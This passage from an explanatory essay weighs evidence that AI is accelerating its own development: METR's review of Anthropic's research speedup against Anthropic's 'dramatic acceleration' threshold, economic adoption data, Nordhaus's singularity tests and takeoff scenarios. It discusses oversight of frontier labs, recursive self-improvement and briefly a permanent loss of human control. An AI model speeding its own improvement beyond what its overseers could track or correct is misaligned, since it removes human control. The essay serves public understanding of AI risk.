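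The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test. A year of data should be enough to detect a doubling, but it can't show that the new rate will last. It is somewhat reassuring that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

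### Separating AI from other causes

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and says this estimate is substantially uncertain. The public version of the study outlines the argument but omits most of the data.

METR first considered the most obvious rival explanation, training compute. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it found that compute had not started growing faster. Steady growth, such as tripling compute every year, helps explain why a company's models keep improving, but not why they have started to improve faster.

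Staffing changes are another possible cause. METR had data on headcount and on who was responsible for which advances, so it could check whether Anthropic had hired many more researchers or benefited from a few exceptional ones. But its headline findings include no statement about staff as firm as the one about training compute.

METR then looked at AI's contribution directly and found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. It was also told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

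The last step of the argument works by elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. If training compute didn't cause the acceleration, some other input must have grown remarkably, and the use of AI at Anthropic certainly has. This is reasonable, but a very good idea about training or a new source of data could also speed up a laboratory for a year without remarkable growth in inputs. METR acknowledges that it may have given such factors too little weight.

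#### What 80 percent refers to

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80 percent estimate therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year over which METR measured the 1.9-fold rise, and AI's average share over that year was probably lower. If AI's share has grown so much, either the overall pace has risen during the year or the other causes have faded. The second would be something of a coincidence, since AI's contribution would have had to grow just as theirs shrank.

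Percentages are also an awkward way to divide the credit, because different causes multiply each other. AI's share depends on which cause we count first, and that choice is arbitrary. If, for example, a larger staff makes research 1.2 times as fast and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast, together they make it 1.92 times as fast. If we count AI first, it adds 0.6 of the extra 0.92, or 65 percent. If we count the staff first, AI adds 0.72, or 78 percent.

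It is even harder to separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending. If Anthropic buys chips to run ten times as many copies of Claude on its research, AI does the additional work, but only because the company bought the chips. Ruling out faster growth in *training* compute doesn't settle how much of the acceleration came from spending more on agents. This may not matter much for safety, since models that improve twice as fast are equally dangerous whatever the cause. But it matters for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, because if it depends on growing budgets, it could end when they stop growing.

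### Twelve times as productive

The most dramatic numbers came from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, employees had reported about half that multiple for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and even if each employee did work 12 times as fast, it wouldn't follow that the company does. METR had similar doubts well before this study, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May (METR 2026). It found that the staff survey cited in the report provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR judged that the report didn't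 adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if employees worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If every doubling of staff speed has the same proportional effect, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of about 5.6-fold. METR's central estimate would then be consistent with employees overstating their productivity by a factor of two. They may overstate it by more. The Redwood paper doubted the fourfold claim and put the actual increase in staff speed at about 1.55 times.

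Code gives a slightly more objective starting point. In a July note, METR (2026) asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer would imply for a researcher's total output. The simplest formula it used is

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that people spent on coding before they had AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the result is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Other assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work barely change this, giving 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

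METR thinks these results may well be too high, because AI tends to write longer code than people do and engineers now have it write things of little value. If AI's code is twice as long for the same purpose, *M* is really 4 and the uplift falls to 2. The company's progress also depends on compute as well as its researchers' output.

The evidence from inside the company is consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but also with a much smaller speedup. It supports METR's 80 percent figure only when combined with the benchmark scores and the lack of a better explanation.

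### Anthropic's threshold and three verdicts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Redwood Research, Anthropic sets this threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress and uses it to assess the risks from automated research. The threshold doesn't require AI to do the research alone, so a laboratory could cross it while people still made all the important decisions.

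In its own risk report of August 14, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

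METR also read a private version of that report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that the pace had risen 1.97-fold on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

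"Not yet" and "plausible" can both be true of the same estimate, but they leave readers with very different impressions. Anyone who saw only the public report would have thought that Anthropic was still some distance from the threshold. METR says that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a new model) put the speedup at a minimum of 1.5 times. That is also compatible with 1.97, but a lower bound doesn't show how close the company was to the threshold.

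METR gave its verdict on November 5 in a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. She said that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This was her own interpretation, not METR's official finding.

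#### Why they differ

The disagreement is partly due to timing. Anthropic's August report and METR's review cover the summer's models, while Cotra was reading an assessment of October. Anthropic finished training at least two more models in between. All three could be right if the pace was slightly below the threshold in July and slightly above it three months later.

They may also use different baselines for Anthropic's pace. In August the company compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The AECI compares the present pace with the past one. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would be 1.2 times the old one. AI has then made research about 1.7 times as fast, below a threshold of two. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent,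 the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI's effect reached a factor of two.

The true effect of AI is probably somewhat larger than 1.7 times, because AI was already helping during the comparison period. If it made research 10 percent faster then, its total effect now is about 1.8 times, which is short of two, though two is well within the uncertainty. AI will therefore have doubled Anthropic's speed before Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it did in the comparison period.

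The judges also need a standard of proof. If 1.9 is the middle of METR's distribution for the AECI, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is something like 40 percent. That is too low to announce that the company has crossed the threshold, but it seems more than enough for an early warning, since a company that waits until it is 95 percent sure may be well past the threshold by then. METR's word "plausible" is appropriate for an early warning. Anthropic's "not yet" is a judgment about what is most likely, and the company's private estimate narrowly supported it.

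None of the three says that a catastrophe is close. METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low but doubted that they were below the threshold. Those two views are consistent if the threshold is an early warning, though a reader who hears only that Anthropic has crossed a safety threshold could easily think the risk is high.

### What the study leaves open

METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Its sources at Anthropic said the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, although there were "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This is consistent with Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which placed none of the work at its highest level in August. Anthropic had therefore not met the strict form of the research threshold, in which people do no essential part of the research, although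 it may have crossed a threshold based on speed. This difference between the two definitions is much what Amdahl's law would suggest.

The doubling may also hold only for work that is easy to grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said it could be overstating its findings for this reason. Progress on "messy" tasks, whose goals are hard to define, may have accelerated less. This limitation matters a great deal for AGI, since most definitions include messy work. It matters less for the feedback loop to the extent that AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making training code run faster.

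METR also sees reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Further automation of research could also raise the pace after the study period.

METR found no evidence that any bottleneck, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This weakens the argument that a shortage of chips will soon stop the acceleration. But METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside experts on chips or data can't check it for mistakes.

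Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation that Claude will lead the company's internal research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR's results make this easier to believe because they remove some reasons to expect a slowdown. They don't prove it, because the extrapolation assumes that AI will take over choosing research directions as steadily as it took over coding.

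The study also covers only one company. Anthropic may have an unusually good coding model or may use its model more heavily than competitors use theirs. METR obtained a lower figure, 1.4, with models from all developers, which is at least a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### McCandlish's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also mentioned METR's view that the pace could, by default, accelerate further, but did not say whether he shared it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

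He defended the redactions while accepting that they made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" and so make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial secrets to protect. But it is stronger for a description of a new training method, which could help a competitor a great deal, than for a single figure for the growth in research staff. That figure would probably be of little use to a competitor, and it would help readers judge how much of the acceleration came from AI.

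METR may be able to publish more in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish says this embedded evaluator program is separate from the November study. If METR repeated its study on those terms, Anthropic would have weaker grounds for removing most of the key evidence.

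McCandlish's statement did not address whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. He left that to a company report, promised for "the coming weeks", on Anthropic's speed of progress and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer Cotra, the report would have to specify whether the factor of two compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace or with that of a laboratory working without AI.

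## What the economy can and cannot show

METR's findings about Anthropic rest mostly on confidential evidence, while anyone can look up economic statistics. If AI had come to match people at most mental work, we might expect to see this in employment, productivity and growth. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI matters only because of its presumed effects on the world, and that these effects will build up too slowly for there to be an AGI moment.

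### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. It has four steps:

1. People care about AGI because of what they expect it to do, such as ending scarcity or causing sudden mass unemployment.
2. AI affects the economy only when people put it to use. Companies have to develop products that work, train their staff and reorganize, and societies have to settle laws and norms. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread in this way.
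3. Reaching a new level of ability therefore has no sudden effect, and a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.
4. When a company releases a system, its eventual effects still depend on choices that people haven't made. A verdict that the system is AGI can "only meaningfully be made retrospectively".

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for two reasons. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the weapon had an immediate impact by helping to end the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor an immediate impact.

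The bomb was obvious to insiders before it was obvious to the public, though. Physicists watched the first explosion in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, but the public learned about the weapon only three weeks later, on August 6, after the United States had used one on Hiroshima.

Productivity gains from AI also depend more on diffusion than harms do. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't need other firms to adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people decide how much power to give an AI, however capable it is, and that businesses have good reasons to supervise it. This may well show that people can prevent sudden harm, but it does not establish their claim that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts".

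### How many firms use AI

The evidence on productivity fits their argument better. The US Census Bureau tracks firms' use of AI in a survey of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups that each answer every 12 weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026)). Since November 2025, it has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. The share that had was 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025, 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, according to the Bureau's results as listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

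Adoption also sped up. The share rose by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to April 19 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks, a pace about 75 percent faster. Some acceleration is normal at this stage because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, but growth along a standard logistic curve would have sped up by only about 14 percent. Individual results are noisy, and one fell by 1.4 points in February, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain. At the recent pace of about ten points a year, three-quarters of firms would be using AI in roughly five years. That is faster than "decades", although using AI for something is much easier than reorganizing a business around it.

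The series has had two breaks. Before November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so the older, lower figures aren't comparable with later ones. In October 2026, following an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share that said yes fell to 24.2 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that nobody has shown that the new wording caused these changes. In the next survey, the share saying yes rose to 25 percent.

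Firms' own plans are a better way to spot a sudden change. Firms report in the survey whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their forecasts have lately been quite accurate. About 9 percent planned to use it at the beginning of 2025, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A government working paper described by TechInformed found that in late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and two quarters later just over 21 percent did. If AI suddenly became far more useful, use should rise well above what firms had planned. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts firms' expectations between December and May at 20 to 23 percent, so the 24.6 percent in October was a small surprise.

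#### Counting something else

The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by researchers at the bureau, therefore also weights firms by employment, and Willison charted large firms separately. Individuals may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey that asked them directly.

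Other figures come from less typical groups. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments. These records miss free tools and AI built into other software, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training program. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

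| Group | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | To October 4, 2026 | 24.6 percent |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | 40.7 percent |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41 percent |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | More than half |
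| Firms in four countries | Survey published in February 2026 | 69 percent |
| Owners from the Goldman Sachs program | August 2026 | 86 percent |

These figures don't show how much anyone uses AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their total output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4 percent. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The survey predates most of the increase in adoption in 2026, and executives may overlook small gains, but a large effect would be hard to miss. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs graduates had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

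### From code to finished software

Low use is only part of the explanation. Even where people use AI heavily, large gains on single tasks can produce smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

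| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

In a study by Demirer and colleagues, developers who adopted AI wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. The researchers think the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. The study wasn't a randomized trial, but before adopting AI, these developers had followed the same trends as the comparison group.

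They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they can't replace each other at all, and above 1 they replace each other so easily that a shortage of one no longer limits output. Suppose that code *C* and human effort *H* count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the stage is

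output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21 percent, and even an infinite amount raises it by only 26 percent. Better AI can raise output past this limit by taking over the human part as well, or by writing code that needs less review.

User adoption was another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large software marketplaces and found a broad increase since mid-2025. But total use of new programs in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra programs are poor, or people need time to find them.

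The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. This gap matters here because most of the code that speeds up AI research is of this kind.

#### The developers' revenue

The leading AI developers' revenue has grown very fast, which can happen even if adoption is slow, because existing customers can buy more. The St. Louis Fed reports that the share of firms paying for Anthropic's products began growing much faster in early 2026, but Ramp's index doesn't measure how heavily those firms use them.

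An AI company can also grow a great deal before it noticeably affects national statistics. If its annual sales rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, they would still equal about a third of 1 percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Revenue also measures what customers pay in the hope of benefiting, which may be more or less than the benefit they get. A financial test of AGI, such as the $100 billion in profits that reportedly figured in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, has the same weakness.

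### Why uneven skills slow adoption

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI is more reliable at some than others. If AI does each of ten tasks correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 60 percent of the time, so people have to check its work.

The time people spend checking AI's work can hide a big improvement in AI. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and AI does it almost instantly but gets it wrong one time in ten. If people spend 20 minutes checking each result and redo the wrong ones themselves, the average time falls to 26 minutes. Cutting the error rate to one in a hundred only lowers the average to about 21 minutes, because people still check every result. If the firm then decides to check one result in ten, the average falls to about two minutes.

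In this example, making AI ten times as reliable speeds up the work by about a quarter, while the change in policy makes the work ten times as fast. So productivity could jump without any new model, or stay flat after a large advance. To change its policy, the firm would have to accept that almost 1 percent of its results were wrong. An advertising agency may accept that much sooner than a hospital. AI's uneven skills make the decision harder, because people can't easily predict which results they need to check.

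### Electric motors in factories

Firms may also have to reorganize before they see much benefit, as factories did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and reached about half only around 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David.

A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after the Pearl Street station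 opened.

This is good evidence that a technology can be excellent for decades before it changes productivity much, but it's a less reliable guide to how long AI will take. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and were reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked, whereas a firm can get a new AI model over the internet the day it is released. AI may also help firms redesign their work, which an electric motor could not do. But firms will still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and employees and regulators may resist.

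In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus answered a similar comparison. An early reader had objected that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Nordhaus accepted this, but said that those technologies multiplied human work, while sufficiently advanced AI would replace the human intelligence behind that work. Reducing a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes output per pilot infinite.

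### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus asked whether economic data could show such a change coming. He defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, roughly the pace of the four-year doubling in Paul Christiano's test.

Computers get cheaper very quickly, but people can't eat computation, and production also needs labor, energy and materials. In Nordhaus's simplest model, output depends on labor and on "information capital", such as computers and software:

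growth of output = *α* × (growth of capital + growth of its productivity) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labor

Here *α* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy, it equals capital's share of national income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, rapidly improving capital takes over more of production and *α* moves towards 1. Growth then accelerates without limit, because the economy produces its own capital. If the elasticity is below 1, *α* falls towards zero, and slow growth in labor limits growth in output. In one simulation, the elasticity was 1.25, labor stayed fixed, and capital became 10 percent more productive each year. Growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

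The model suggests what should happen as a singularity approaches, and Nordhaus compared this with US data up to about 2015.

| What the data should show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
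| A rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital making up more of all capital | Rising, although the share of computers had fallen recently | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, in case official figures miss gains within it | No broad acceleration | Negative |

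Each sign could have a cause other than a singularity. For example, some of the increase in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors. A convincing case would therefore need most of the signs to appear together, with productivity growth rising well above its historical range.

Nordhaus also extrapolated the two positive results. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when about 80 percent of income goes to capital. Capital's share of American income was roughly 40 percent in 2015 and, rising at just under half a percentage point a year, would reach 80 percent around 2100. He estimated that the share of information capital was more than a century away from the level at which growth takes off.

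Nordhaus's tests gave a fair picture of the economy in 2015, but the extrapolations from them are much less reliable. In his simulation, growth rises slowly for decades and then explodes, so a straight line drawn through the early years would put the explosion far too late. The elasticity could also change, because AGI would presumably make it much easier to replace labor with capital, and data from before large language models can't show when that will happen. The elasticity of 0.25 in software is a reason not to assume it has already happened, although that figure comes from a single industry and measures something narrower than Nordhaus's economy-wide figure.

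Even if current expectations came true, these tests would barely detect the change. The executives' forecast of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

### What could happen inside one company

A laboratory could automate AI research without selling the result to anyone. If it employed 5,000 people, they would make up about one in 30,000 American workers, too few to affect national productivity figures even if each became ten times as productive. Its answer to the Census survey wouldn't change either, since it presumably already reported using AI. METR's evidence suggests that by October 2026 Anthropic had roughly doubled the pace at which it improved its models, while three in four American businesses still weren't reporting any use of AI.

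This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because diffusion through the economy limits the feedback loop in AI research much less than it limits AI's other effects. The laboratory builds the tools, uses them and benefits from the results. It needs chips and electricity, so its spending might show up in economic data, but investment in AI was already rising for other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They doubt that AI progress can accelerate indefinitely, because of limits on computing power and the need to collect data from the real world. But they say they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it could cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if AI spread slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

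#### Years of progress per year

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that disagreement about how much would change after AGI, and how quickly, has always been central to the debate over AI's dangers. She thinks this disagreement has become harder to see now that both sides expect powerful AI soon. In February 2026, she suspected that many people who weren't very worried about AI expected AGI soon but thought it would take a long time to transform the world. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often define it weakly, which makes the wait between AGI and superintelligence seem longer than under a stricter definition.

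To make the disagreement measurable, she proposes looking at physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how much faster these fields would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. The answer is given as the number of years of progress, at the average rate of the past twenty years or so, that the fields would make in each calendar year. If batteries had been improving by 7 percent a year, for example, a year in which they doubled in quality would count as about ten years of progress.

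Cotra describes three answers:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days.
- **Slow takeoff.** The feedback loop also needs robots and factories that can build more chips, so it takes years. People see physical changes before AI can do all of the science.
- **No takeoff.** AI speeds up research modestly, or only prevents it from slowing down. The most advanced economies go on growing by about 2 percent a year, or perhaps half a point more.

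People who hold these views could all agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still interpret the statistics for 2027 very differently. In the fast scenario, physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion, so Cotra's measure would stay close to one year of progress per calendar year and then rise to hundreds with almost no warning. The slow scenario is much easier to detect, because new factories, robots and power stations come first.

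Her measure registers progress sooner than economic output does, since a laboratory can demonstrate a better battery years before it affects national income. But it is harder to calculate, because someone has to decide how to combine progress in very different fields. It is most useful for making people state what they expect AGI to change.

### Questions that economic data settle

Economic data can show how fast firms are adopting AI and whether it has raised their productivity. They are good enough to rule out an economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense in 2026, because growth of 20 percent a year would be obvious. They can also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will take decades to spread. If productivity growth tripled within a few years of an AI advance, that prediction would be wrong, whether or not people called the AI AGI.

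Economic statistics can't show whether AI can do a job that no employer has given it, or how close a laboratory is to automating its own research. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a laboratory has secretly automated all of its research, and that if it had, there is a 90 percent chance the statistics would show nothing unusual for the first year. A year of ordinary statistics should lower her estimate only to about 9 percent. She would learn far more from the laboratory's own records.

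## Fixing a date after the fact

Outsiders usually see a laboratory's records months late, if at all, so most people who want to date a threshold in AI will have to do so in retrospect. Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. According to The Week, Gary Marcus doubts that even later generations will agree on a "single magic moment".

### Why people miss a threshold as they cross it

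In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected no event to serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one participant in ten did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps even people who have already seen smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

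He also argued that the people doing the work can badly misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

The essay explains well why people might keep quiet about something they can all see. It fits 2026 less well, because the heads of several AI companies have publicly announced AGI or the singularity. Their announcements don't bring people to agreement, because the speakers gain from being believed and don't share a definition.

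Another explanation is that the threshold is too blurred to notice up close. *Ord Clouds*, by brainlenses, describes a comparison by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Hikers see a mountain with a cloud around its peak and wonder how they will know when they have entered the cloud. As they climb, the air gets hazier, but they never reach the sharp edge they saw from the valley.

Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. The traveler crosses the event horizon and can never return, yet everything seems the same. Physicists define the horizon by whether light from a given point will ever escape. That depends on what happens later, so no instrument on board could show the traveler where the horizon is.

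If AGI resembles the cloud, people looking back should report an interval, because more information could give the hikers a range of times for when they entered the cloud but never an exact one. A permanent loss of human control over AI may have a true date if it resembles a black hole's horizon, which has an exact position that the traveler can't detect. Finding that date afterwards would not help anyone turn back.

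People also tend to stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence, half seriously, as whatever machines haven't done yet. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn that people get used to new abilities so quickly that it is difficult to judge how fast AI is improving. When the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, reasoning models were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day and found them unremarkable. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent.

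Sometimes, though, people are right to withdraw the label. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Anyone who had chosen that benchmark as the criterion for human-level reading would have had a precise date for that milestone, even though models hadn't reached it.

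### The Turing test as a precedent

When Turing proposed his test in 1950, he predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of typed conversation.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a long delay between the first claims of success and general agreement. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but in versions that knowledgeable observers would not accept. By 2029, computers would routinely pass versions that seemed valid, but people would still argue about whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence in all its diversity.

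An early claim of this kind came in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of its judges. Many experts, including Kurzweil, rejected the claim.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better experiment. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, judges chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36 percent of the time.

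This is strong evidence that AI can pass a version of the Turing test close to the original, but it did not produce a consensus that machines had become intelligent. Seth calls the test one of "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and says the benchmark has moved because what it takes to convince people changes.

Some people can deny that AI has passed the Turing test without changing their standard for passing. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, and they wrote down strict rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must fool at least two of the judges, and the judges' rankings must place it at least as high as two of the three people. Jones and Bergen's study, which used five-minute conversations, falls far short of these requirements.

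AI passed the Turing test in 2014 or 2025, or has yet to pass it, depending on whose rules one accepts. Kurzweil was right to expect an argument, and it may continue even if he wins the bet, because many critics dispute what the test measures and a better result would not change their minds.

### How economists date recessions

Economists have been dating gradual changes for much longer. In the United States, the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit organization, decides when recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme decline can qualify even if it is short, and the committee counted the collapse of early 2020 as a recession although it lasted only two months.

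The committee looks at several monthly measures, including employment, personal income, consumer spending and industrial production. It has no fixed formula for combining them, but in recent decades it has given the most weight to payroll employment and to real income excluding government transfers. The table shows how long the committee took to announce each turning point since 1990.

| Recession | Delay in announcing the start | Delay in announcing the end |
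|---|---|---|
| July 1990 to March 1991 | 9 months | 21 months |
| March to November 2001 | 8 months | 20 months |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 12 months | 15 months |
| February to April 2020 | 4 months | 15 months |

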